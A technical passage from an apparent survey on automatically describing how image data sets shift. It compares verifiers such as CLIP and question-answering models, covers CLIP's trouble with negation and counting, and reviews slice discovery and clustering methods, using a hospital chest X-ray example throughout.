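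This conversion doesn't work for similarities. The 0.89 in the example could come from pacemakers in the images, but it could also arise if no image showed one and the new machines' images were all slightly closer to the sentence. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a small change in every image can produce the same value as a new object in many of them.

The choice of ranking statistic made little difference on VisDiffBench. On its hard pairs, Acc@1 was 0.61 with AUROC, 0.60 with the difference in mean similarity and 0.58 with the p-value of a t-test. VisDiff also uses the t-test to discard candidates with a p-value above 0.05.

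When comparing images of birds and airplanes in the sky, VisDiff ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight", probably because CLIP's scores for the seagull sentence separated the two sets slightly better across many images. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the ranking to AUROC's sensitivity to outliers, but this is doubtful because with 100 images per set, one extreme image can change the AUROC by at most 0.01.

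### VisDiff's comparison of the three

Dunlap and colleagues compared verifiers by keeping the caption proposer fixed and changing only the component that ranked its candidates. The table gives Acc@1 and then Acc@5.

| Verifier (2023) | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, CLIP | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| Image questions, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
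| Caption questions, Vicuna-1.5 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 |

On the hard pairs, both question verifiers did worse than GPT-4's own ordering of its candidates, which scored 0.54 and 0.68 without a verifier. The verifiers moved good descriptions down the list more often than up.

Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's lead mainly to its continuous scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers. If "salmon sushi" and "orange sushi" both get a yes on nearly every image in one set and a no on nearly every image in the other, the two candidates tie, but similarity scores could still show which fits better. They attribute the gap between the two verifiers that answer yes-or-no questions to the detail lost in captions.

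The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the verifiers use different models as well as different types of score. LLaVA-1.5 was much weaker than GPT-4V as a proposer on the same benchmark, so it may have given many wrong answers as a verifier. A question-answering model computes a probability for "yes" before it answers, and using that probability as the score would have separated the two explanations.

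### GSCLIP and its negated sentences

Zhu and colleagues had used CLIP as a verifier a year earlier in GSCLIP, with a more elaborate score. GSCLIP's candidates come from two generators, neither of which uses the images, so the method relies entirely on the verifier to find the shift. One generator fills templates such as "a photo of a [slot] with [slot]" with labels from the data set's annotations. The other uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete openings such as "a photo of a cat that", and keeps every completion above a certain probability.

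GSCLIP compares collections that show the same main object, for example two sets of cat photographs. It pairs each candidate s, such as "a photo of a cat with grass", with a negated version s′, "a photo of a cat without grass". It then subtracts their CLIP vectors and projects each image onto the result:

d_s = e_s − e_s′

v(x, s) = |e_x · d_s|.

Since e_x · d_s equals e_x · e_s − e_x · e_s′, the projection measures how much better the image matches one sentence than the other. The part the sentences share, "a photo of a cat", should cancel out. GSCLIP computes this value for every image in both collections and runs a t-test on the two lists. It accepts a candidate if the p-value is below 0.05 and ranks the accepted candidates by p-value, lowest first.

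Because the formula takes an absolute value, an image that matches "with grass" better by 0.02 gets the same score as one that matches "without grass" better by 0.02. If images in one collection match "with grass" better and images in the other match "without grass" better, the t-test may find no difference between the collections. A significant result also doesn't show which collection contains more grass. For the hospital, "with a pacemaker" could rank first whether pacemakers had become more common or rarer.

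Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on MetaShift, a collection of 12,868 sets of natural photographs in 410 classes, with labels for what appears alongside the main object. They drew 100 random pairs of sets with the same main object. A description counted as correct if it contained the label of either set, so the test didn't check the direction of the shift. With only template candidates, an average of 66 per object, a correct description came first in 30% of pairs and was among the first five in 63%. The verifier therefore ranks candidates much better than chance, since a random ordering would achieve about 3% and 15% if two of the 66 candidates are correct.

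On a companion data set about attributes such as colour, GSCLIP scored 34% and 71%. The 71% is much weaker evidence than the 63%, because this test had only 14 candidates per object on average, and a random ordering of 14 candidates with two correct ones would score about 14% and 60%.

Adding GPT-2's candidates brought the total to thousands per object. The share of MetaShift pairs with an exact label in the top five then fell from 63% to 46%, or to 54% when synonyms also counted. Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-2's sentences are better and so rank above the template ones. But the drop could also have happened because thousands of extra candidates gave wrong descriptions more chances to score well by luck. When synonyms counted, GPT-2's sentences still beat a control that built candidates from common Wikipedia words, which reached 42%.

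### Negation

GSCLIP depends on CLIP giving different vectors to "with grass" and "without grass", and later work found that CLIP does this poorly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had models choose which of four sentences matched an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct sentence was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation. CLIP did worse than guessing (25%) on negations because it often chose a sentence like "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, where the word "dog" matches the picture and the "not" has little effect.

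Models trained on medical data also have trouble with negation. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical models related to CLIP on chest X-rays. The models first chose between "shows Lung Opacity" and the name of another condition, and then between "shows" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy dropped by 15.8% for one model and 33.2% for the other when the choice involved negation. A hospital would probably use an embedding model trained on X-rays and their reports, such as CheXzero, but it should test the model on negated sentences before relying on such sentences.

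One cause is the training data, because people rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contain a negation that is true of the image. They tested five sizes of CLIP and found that larger models were hardly better at handling negation. The table shows their results and those of two OpenAI models from 2024 that answer questions about images. People scored 100% on all three tests.

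| Ability | CLIP, five sizes | GPT-4o | o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 11.5–13.2% | 22.2% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Position of two objects | 26.0–30.6% | 91.5% | 97.6% | 25% |
| Counting from 2 to 10 | 43.4–64.1% | 90.9% | 88.2% | 11.1% |

CLIP's text network does encode negation, but the similarity score makes little use of it. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. It was at least 99% accurate at one of the middle layers. Shifting the activations in the direction the classifier learned improved CLIP's image search for queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The top image fit the query 54.3% of the time,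 up from 44.9%.

If CLIP treated a sentence as a loose collection of words, "grass" and "cat" would both cancel in GSCLIP's difference vector d_s, leaving little more than "with" minus "without". That vector would be nearly the same for every candidate, and GSCLIP couldn't rank them. GSCLIP scores 30% on MetaShift, against about 3% by chance, which shows that d_s keeps some information about the grass.

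Zhu and colleagues also tried a general sentence, "a photo of a cat", in place of the negated one and report comparable performance. The later findings favour the general sentence, because subtracting it from "a photo of a cat with grass" should leave roughly "grass", and CLIP does not have to represent "without". The subtraction is still approximate. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) points to evidence that CLIP's embeddings lack the regular arithmetic of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

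VisDiff does not subtract sentences, but its proposer can still write a negative candidate such as "no pleural effusion". An operator can avoid the problem by removing the "no" and swapping the data sets to look for a finding that has become rarer.

### Word order, counting and visible text

A verifier based on similarity also has trouble with which property belongs to which object. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, prove that part of this problem is geometric. For an image of a car and a ball to match both "car" and "ball", its vector has to lie midway between the vectors of the two objects. A colour adds a small vector of its own, and it adds the same one to any object. An image of a red car and a black ball therefore ends up at

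car + ball + red + black,

which is also where a black car and a red ball end up. Similar arguments show that an embedding that represents basic content correctly can't also meet their requirements for position or negation.

The proof assumes a simplified world and exact requirements, so it doesn't predict how often a real verifier fails. Real embeddings also keep more information than the idealised ones. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers recovered the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's text vectors with over 80% accuracy, regardless of how many objects the text described. For image vectors, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Much of the failure therefore occurs when CLIP compares an image vector with a text vector.

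The verifier uses that comparison. On a test of which shape had which colour, Kang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 22.2% for CLIP and 13.3% for SigLIP, a later model of the same kind. Guessing gives 25%. At the hospital, a verifier built on such a model might give almost the same score to "fluid on the left, clear lung on the right" and its mirror image. Dunlap and colleagues found that VisDiff ranked descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low for this reason. They also found that small changes in wording could change the similarity considerably, so two paraphrases of one candidate may be far apart in the ranking.

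CLIP does better at counting, as Kamath and colleagues' results show, although their counting images came from the data these versions of CLIP were trained on. *CountVideoBench* (2026) summarises earlier findings that CLIP tends to favour a few common numbers whatever the object. If the hospital's new patients have more leads or tubes per image, a candidate such as "chest X-ray with three tubes" is a poor way to detect the change. "Chest X-ray with tubes" only requires CLIP to recognise whether tubes are present, though it would miss a rise from one tube to three.

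CLIP also responds to text visible in the image. Dunlap and colleagues cite the known example of an apple with a label reading "iPod", which CLIP classifies as an iPod. X-rays often carry printed letters and words. If the new machines print "CARDIAC UNIT" in a corner, the similarity to "enlarged heart" may rise even though no patient's heart has changed. Both GSCLIP and VisDiff have this weakness. GSCLIP's subtraction doesn't help, because the printed text matches the part of the sentence that the subtraction is meant to isolate.

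### Whether current models verify better

VisDiff's question verifiers used small models from 2023, so their poor results are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. By 2024, question-answering models were already much better than CLIP at handling position and counting. Sammani and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to judge whether retrieved images fit their queries, asking separately about the main content and about the object that should be absent. A shift verifier can likewise split a complicated description into simple questions.

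Current models still make perceptual errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Several models failed a question asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, which combines counting and negation, two of CLIP's weak points.

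These figures overstate the error rate to expect on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once. But most radiology questions are harder than counting mugs. Some verifier errors are acceptable, because the comparison requires accurate averages rather than a correct answer for every image. If a verifier answers yes for 97% of images with a pacemaker and for 3% of those without, a true prevalence difference of 0.05 shrinks only slightly, to 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.047. Errors that are more frequent in one data set than in the other are more serious, because they can create a difference where none exists.

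Inconsistency between variants is a particular concern for verifiers, because they give the model each candidate in only one wording. The hospital could ask about its most important candidates in two or three wordings and check whether the shares agree. Repeating the same wording helps only with random errors. A model that regularly mistakes a surgical clip for part of a pacemaker will probably do so each time.

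The best model overall may not be the best verifier for a given description. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour, for example. Before the benchmark included GPT-6 Astra, all eight models tested got the same 16% of its 2,876 questions wrong in all three runs. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, found that models counted reliably when an image contained one type of shape but often failed when it mixed several. It would be sensible for a radiologist to label whether the description applies to each of about a hundred images from each side, and compare the labels with the verifier's answers.

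A hospital could combine two verifiers by ranking all 30 candidates with CLIP and then checking the best five with a question-answering model, which takes 15,000 questions instead of 90,000. However, CLIP's weaknesses might keep a true description about the left lung off the shortlist, so the better model would never check it. Alternatively, the hospital could give a current model one X-ray at a time with all 30 questions in the same prompt. That takes 3,000 longer passes and needs no shortlist, but the model's answer to one question may influence its answers to the others.

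## Grouping the data before describing it

A verifier scores one sentence at a time, but a shift may consist of several unrelated changes. The hospital has new machines and older patients, and no short sentence covers both. Zhong and colleagues recognised this limit in 2022 and suggested joining several descriptions with "and". That works only when the changes affect the same items. The description "has a dark border and a strongly curved spine" would miss a frail patient whose image has no border.

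Another approach is to sort the images into groups that look alike, find the groups that have grown or shrunk, and describe each of those separately. This also gives the proposer more relevant examples. If 8% of June's images show a strongly curved spine, a random sample of 20 would typically contain one or two of them, while nearly all the images in a sample from the right group might show one.

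### Comparing the size of each cluster

The operator pools the reference and deployment images and computes an embedding for each. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings. The k-means algorithm, for example, places k centres, then repeatedly assigns each image to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its images' embeddings, until the assignments stop changing. The operator counts how many images in each cluster come from each data set, and has a proposer describe the clusters whose share of the images differs between the two sets.

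Clustering the two data sets together means the operator doesn't have to guess which old cluster corresponds to which new one. *SST-BERT at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) uses this procedure to study how word meanings change. It clusters a word's vectors from two collections of texts together and counts how many vectors in each cluster come from each collection. A cluster with members from only one collection suggests that the word has gained or lost a sense.

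Suppose the hospital has 1,000 images on each side, and one cluster holds 20 reference images and 80 deployment images. Its share has risen from p_r = 0.02 to p_d = 0.08. The pooled share is p = 100/2,000 = 0.05, and the standard test for a difference between two shares gives

z = (p_d − p_r) / √(p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.06 / 0.0097 ≈ 6.2.

If nothing had changed, z would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, so 6.2 is strong evidence that the cluster has grown.

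The test assumes that the images are independent of each other, which is often false in a hospital. Three patients who had an X-ray nearly every day in June could supply most of those 80 images. Counting each patient once avoids this. The clusters' shares also add up to 1, so when one share grows, others must shrink, even if the same patients keep coming. The number of images per month in each cluster shows whether a group has really become smaller.

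### What a cluster contains and what changed inside it

Suppose the images in the growing cluster show strongly curved spines, which are common in old age. The proposer can find this only by comparing the cluster with images outside it. Comparing the cluster's 80 deployment images with its 20 reference images would instead show what has changed among patients of this kind, which is probably the dark borders from the new machines. It would miss the curved spines because both sets show them.

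Comparing the cluster with outside images can also mislead, because deployment images make up 80% of the cluster but only 48% of the other 1,900 images. If 95% of deployment images and 2% of reference images have a dark border, the border appears on 76% of the cluster and 47% of the rest. "Has a dark border" would then look like a property of the cluster, although it has nothing to do with spines. Comparing the cluster's June images only with other June images removes this effect.

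The items in a cluster can also change while the cluster's share of the data stays the same. For each prototype, such as a k-means centre, Babbar and colleagues therefore compute the change in the share of items closest to it and the change in those items' average distance from it. In census data on men and women, the average distances were similar but the shares differed greatly. Men were overrepresented near a prototype aged 40 with 13 years of education and an income of at least $50,000. A change in distance indicates that the items within a cluster differ, but a proposer still has to identify how.

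In a test on Wikipedia text, the system of Zhong and colleagues scored 0.80 and a person scored 0.77. The system compared each of ten clusters, drawn at random from 64, with all the other sentences, so the test covered only descriptions of what a cluster contains. It didn't compare text from before and after a change, so the scores are little evidence of how well the system would describe a change inside a cluster.

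### Domino and its use of labels

Much of the work on describing clusters comes from slice discovery, which looks for groups of examples, called slices, on which a classifier makes unusually many errors. For example, some classifiers for collapsed lungs rely on chest drains, which are used to treat the condition, and often fail on patients without one. Hospitals rarely record drains in a searchable form, so researchers usually can't look up the error rate for those patients.

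Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced the first slice discovery method that also describes its slices in words. Domino takes each image's embedding e, its correct label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ, and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. It looks for the groups S₁, S₂, … that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(e_i∣S_j) · [P(y_i∣S_j) · P(ŷ_i∣S_j)]^γ.

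P(S_j) is the size of group j. P(e_i∣S_j) is a bell-shaped distribution around the group's centre, so it favours groups of similar images. The terms in brackets favour groups whose members share a label and a prediction, such as healthy patients whom the classifier marks as ill. Raising γ gives errors more weight relative to similarity. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, fitted 25 groups, and kept those in which predictions and labels differed most.

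To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference. For chest X-rays, the list held 159,830 passages from radiology reports. Like VisDiff's subtraction proposer, Domino subtracts embeddings, but it selects an existing phrase instead of generating one.

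The researchers built 1,235 test cases with a known failing slice: 984 with ordinary photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. They made classifiers fail on the slice by giving them few training examples of it, teaching them a misleading correlation, or corrupting the slice's labels. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%.

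These scores are based on whichever discovered slice best matched the known one. An operator wouldn't know which slice that was and would have to look through all of them. When the classifier had learned a misleading correlation, simply sorting the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives often worked better than Domino.

Using CLIP's embeddings instead of the classifier's own internal vectors made finding slices of photographs nearly 15 percentage points more accurate. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected ordinary CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained joint embeddings on X-rays and their reports.

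At the hospital, the correct labels for June's images may not be available when the alarm goes off. Several parts of Domino then stop working:

- The mixture model loses its label term and can group images only by appearance and prediction.
- Domino can't select the failing slices, because this requires comparing predictions with labels.
- The class average in the description step has to come from predicted classes, which are least reliable where the classifier fails.

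The embeddings and the phrase search still work. The operator could combine them with the comparison of cluster shares, which would show that a group has grown but not that the classifier fails on it. The hospital could also run Domino on its labelled validation images, then assign June's images to the slices by embedding and prediction. Growth in a slice with many errors would be a warning sign, but this method would miss any failure that began with the new machines.

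Another objection to Domino, from *CB-SLICE* (2026), is that a separate model such as CLIP has no connection to the classifier's internal workings, so its description may be wrong about why the classifier fails. This is a serious problem for debugging a classifier but less so for describing a shift, where the description only has to be true of the data.

### Adding reports and metadata

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use radiology reports and metadata as well as images. The framework turns each image's metadata into a short text, embeds the image, report and metadata text with BioMedCLIP, a joint embedding model for medicine, and concatenates the three vectors. To explain a slice, it finds words with more weight in the texts of the slice's images than in those of correctly classified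 images of the same class.

The researchers trained chest X-ray classifiers with deliberate flaws and ran each test 100 times on 300 images, of which 20% belonged to the failing group. The table gives the average share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to that group, using the best of up to five slices. The last row shows the group's share of all misclassified images, without clustering.

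| Data used (2026) | Classifier relies on medical devices | Few side views in training | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did best on side views because it records the view directly. But with wrong labels, more than half the runs on metadata alone produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the mixture model's preference for large clusters, and all versions improved when the failing group made up 30% of the images. Images, reports and metadata together sometimes did worse than images alone.

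In the wrong-label test, the most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines take frontal images, so the word pointed to the right group, but a reader without radiology training might have blamed the machines.

### Starting from a hypothesis

Methods that cluster first can find only slices whose members lie close together in the embedding. Examples that share a property such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person" may be spread across many clusters. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order for object detectors, which locate things like cars and faces in photographs. It first generates hypotheses about when the detector fails, then finds the matching objects, and only then examines the errors.

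Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, generates hypotheses from two sources. It lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", based on a description of the task, and it adds hypotheses based on recurring features in captions of sampled image regions. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, then judges whether each object fits each hypothesis. The score is the model's probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it preserves the model's uncertainty.

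If a hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD takes the objects with scores above 0.5, fits straight lines to small ranges of scores, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Since a range may hold as few as five objects, a steep slope could easily arise by chance. The researchers also tried a stricter rank-correlation test with a correction for testing many hypotheses. It selected slices about equally well, which suggests that most of the benefit did not come from slopes that were steep by chance.

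For the main evaluation, three vision researchers defined 21 types of detection failure, and annotators marked the matching objects in about 12,000 images. On average, 73% of the top ten objects for a failure type were correct. HiBug2, which labels objects with tags and searches for combinations of tags associated with errors, reached 63%, and an adapted clustering method reached 28%.

GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 hypotheses to HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. The hypotheses covered 90% of the known failure types, while the tag combinations covered 71%. Of the hypotheses, 74% were relevant to at least one known type, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged their relevance, which may have raised the 74% figure. Zhang and colleagues had also replaced all predictions outside the known slices with correct answers,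 which removed other errors that could have misled the system.

Hypotheses based on the task description alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on captions and 0.73 for both together. Most of the performance therefore came from what the language model had already learned about everyday objects, and it may have learned much less about one hospital's export settings.

GH-ESD's final test measures errors, so it needs labels. Without labels, the hospital could still test how well each hypothesis separates June images from validation images. This is the usual combination of proposer and verifier, except that some candidate hypotheses come from general knowledge instead of samples.

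*DrML* looks for failures without using images. It relies on a joint image-text embedding, where a classifier trained on image vectors can, under certain conditions, also work on sentence vectors. If the hospital's classifier were built on such an embedding, an engineer could enter "a healthy chest X-ray of a patient with a strongly curved spine" and see whether the classifier predicted pneumonia. The sentence supplies the label, so the engineer could test many cases before the radiologists' labels arrive. But the classifier has to respond to the sentence much as it would to a matching X-ray, which the hospital would need to check on labelled images.

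### When the clusters are wrong

The number of clusters can determine whether a change is visible. The table shows how dividing the data differently affects the cluster of curved spines, which grows from 20 to 80 images.

| How the algorithm groups these images | Reference images | Deployment images | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 20 | 80 | 6.2 |
| Together with 400 images from each side | 420 | 480 | 2.7 |
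| Split into five equal clusters, each with | 4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Together with a group that shrinks from 200 to 140 | 220 | 220 | 0 |

An operator testing 25 clusters might require a z of about 3.1 to allow for the number of tests, and would then detect the change only in the first row. In the last row, one group's growth exactly cancels the other's decline.

The right number of clusters depends on the purpose. Kulinski and Inouye let users choose it according to how much detail they want, and Babbar and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in choosing prototypes. The hospital could repeat the analysis with, say, 10, 25 and 50 clusters to see which changes keep appearing.

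Some algorithms determine the number of clusters from the data. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for examining the errors of object detectors, uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and sets aside isolated points as noise. This keeps unrelated errors out of the clusters, but it could also discard the first few images of a new kind of patient.

A cluster may also mix several kinds of image. If 60% of its members show curved spines and 40% show patients turned to one side, a proposer may mention only the spines, or give a vague description such as "unusual posture". The verifier can detect this by measuring how many of the cluster's members fit the description. It should then score the description on all the images, inside and outside the cluster, because the operator needs to know how much more common curved spines have become in the whole dataset.

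A person can help separate a mixed group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a labeller judges whether selected items belong to a slice, and the system uses the answers to improve its estimate of the slice over several rounds. The experiments use toxic text, but a radiologist could label images of curved spines in the same way.

The most difficult problem is that the clusters depend on which image features most affect the embeddings. If the encoder, the network that computes the embeddings, responds strongly to dark borders, it may separate images from the old and new machines so completely that hardly any cluster contains both. Every cluster's share then changes, and the analysis shows nothing about the patients. Cropping the borders before computing the embeddings would help in this case.

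An encoder's embeddings can also leave out differences that matter. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that training makes networks insensitive to differences in how images were taken, so clustering their embeddings misses failures caused by those differences. They instead clustered X-rays by how much of each image's signal lies in coarse shapes and how much in fine detail.

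On one public collection, the classifier's AUROC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.645 in the worst cluster, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 in groups defined by age, sex or view. Picking the worst of several clusters exaggerates the difference somewhat, and the comparison did not include clusters of embeddings. But for every number of clusters from 2 to 10, the performance of several types of classifier varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size.

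Halimi and colleagues found that visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation in performance. A captioning model's output would probably not mention what distinguishes such a cluster, so a proposer that reads the captions could not describe it. The hospital's engineers could still compare the cluster's machine models and export settings, and might find a cause that isn't visible in the images.

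## Finding changes that affect a small share of the data

Some changes affect only a few of a hospital's images. For example, a new type of implant might appear on one X-ray in a hundred. An algorithm that sorts the images into 25 clusters will probably group those X-rays with many others, and a proposer that reads captions of 20 random images from each side will seldom receive enough captions of the implant X-rays to notice a pattern.

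### How many rare images a sample contains

If a share q of June's images are of a new kind, a random sample of n images contains none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A single new image may not help, because the proposer can't distinguish it from the other unusual images that any sample contains. The table therefore also shows how often a sample contains at least three new images.

| Share of new images | At least one in 20 | At least three in 20 | Sample size for a 95% chance of at least three |
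|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 79% | 30 |
| 5% | 64% | 8% | 124 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% | 628 |

VisDiff draws three separate samples, which helps a little. If new images make up 5% of the data, there is a 21% chance that at least one of the three samples contains three or more of them.

The hospital's pacemakers are a harder case because some of the reference images show them too. Their share rose from 4% to 9%, so a sample of 20 images contains an average of 0.8 pacemakers in the reference data and 1.8 in the June data. The June sample contains more pacemakers than the reference sample in 62% of draws and fewer in 16%. It contains at least three more in only 16% of draws, and even then the captions have to mention them.

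The verifier, which scores every image, can detect a change of a given size more easily when the property is rare. A rise from 0% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both prevalence differences of 0.05. With 1,000 images on each side and correct yes/no answers, the test for a difference between two shares gives z = 7.2 for the first and only 2.2 for the second, because a share near 50% varies much more from sample to sample. The main difficulty with rare new content is therefore getting a proposer to mention it.

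### Tests on mixed and diluted data

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on noisier data by swapping images between the two sets of each hard pair in VisDiffBench. Purity ranged from 100%, where they swapped nothing, to 0%, where they swapped half the images so that both sets had the same mixture. Acc@1 fell from 63% at 100% purity to 49% at 40% and near zero at 0%. They conclude that VisDiff is robust to noise.

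The test provides little evidence about rare changes, however, because the property that distinguishes the two sets holds for half of all the images at any purity. At 40% purity, 30% of the images in each set have been swapped with images from the other. A property that originally held for every image in one set and none in the other now holds for 70% and 30%, so samples of 20 contain about 14 and 6 examples of it. Purity in this test equals the difference in prevalence, which is 0.4 here and 0.05 for the pacemakers.

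Truetsch and colleagues therefore added a test of dilution to their benchmark of traffic images. They add similar but irrelevant images to both sets and measure the concentration,

c = n_S / (n_S + n_D),

where n_S is the number of original images in a set and n_D the number added. At a concentration of 0.05, a property that used to hold for all the deployment images and none of the reference images holds for 5% and 0%. Their motivating example is a driving dataset in which 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, a concentration of about 0.00005.

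On 39 pairs of image sets, accuracy stayed about the same down to a concentration (the share of relevant images) of 0.5, then fell quickly. None of the methods could reliably describe a difference at very low concentrations. Accuracy fell fastest for the method that makes a single pass over 100 images per side, which Truetsch and colleagues attribute to its lack of a verifier that scores the full sets. The proposer's samples also matter, because a sample of 20 contains about ten relevant images at a concentration of 0.5 but only about one at 0.05.

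The same two-stage method did produce correct descriptions of moderately common differences in real data. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston, they found evidence supporting all eight top descriptions, though some of it was indirect, such as average temperatures for "people wearing t-shirts". Several of the eight concerned construction workers. Three had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.55, which also suggests that a true description can score low.

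### Comparing features across all the images

Comparing the embeddings of all the images before using a language model is an alternative to drawing larger samples. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways and combines the results. The first uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an embedding h as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

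z = σ(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b.

The function σ keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. In Flora and colleagues' main setting, about 20 features are active per image. With these penalties, many features each come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as surfboards or stripes.

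LatentDiff computes the features of every image. For feature j, it makes one histogram of the activations in the deployment data, π_d, and one for the reference data, π_r. It measures how far the histograms differ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(π_d, π_r) = ½ KL(π_d ‖ η) + ½ KL(π_r ‖ η), with η = ½(π_d + π_r).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/η) over the values of the first distribution. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap. The JSD doesn't show which data set has more of the feature, so LatentDiff uses the sign of the difference in mean activation to determine this.

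The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) suits rare content. The three changes below, each to a feature that is either on or off, have the same prevalence difference, but the JSD is largest for the feature that was absent before.

| Share of reference images | Share of deployment images | Prevalence difference | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 4% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.002 |

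LatentDiff names each feature by comparing its direction in CLIP's space with the vectors of 20,000 common English words and keeping the five closest. Before ranking the features, it drops the half that respond least consistently to similar images. It also drops the 10% that are most active across both data sets, because these usually represent what the two have in common. The output is a ranked list of words such as "surfboard". This list is less informative than a sentence, but it doesn't depend on which images a sample contains.

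### Captioning only the most distinctive images

LatentDiff's second method looks for the images that are most typical of one data set and least typical of the other. It ranks them by the density ratio,

r(h) = p_d(h) / p_r(h),

which is how much more likely the embedding h is in the deployment data than in the reference data. Estimating two densities in a space of hundreds of dimensions is very difficult, but a classifier can estimate the ratio directly. Flora and colleagues train a small network f to predict whether an embedding comes from the deployment data, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f(h))). If the network is accurate, Bayes' rule gives

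f(h) = log r(h) + log(n_d / n_r),

where n_d and n_r are the sizes of the two data sets. The last term is the same for every image, so ranking by f is the same as ranking by the density ratio.

The ranking can be good even when the classifier's accuracy is poor. Suppose 5% of June's images and 0.5% of the reference images show the new implant, and the data are otherwise alike. With equal numbers of images from each set, even a classifier with a perfect estimate of the ratio identifies an image's source only 52% of the time, because most images are about equally likely to have come from either set. But the ratio is 10 for images with the implant and 0.95 for the others, so the images with the implant all rank at the top.

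LatentDiff captions ten images from each end of the ranking with BLIP-2 and has GPT-5-mini describe the difference. Using three to five images from each end gave nearly the same results as using more. Training the network usually takes less than 15 seconds once the embeddings exist. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system used a similar classifier to choose its texts.

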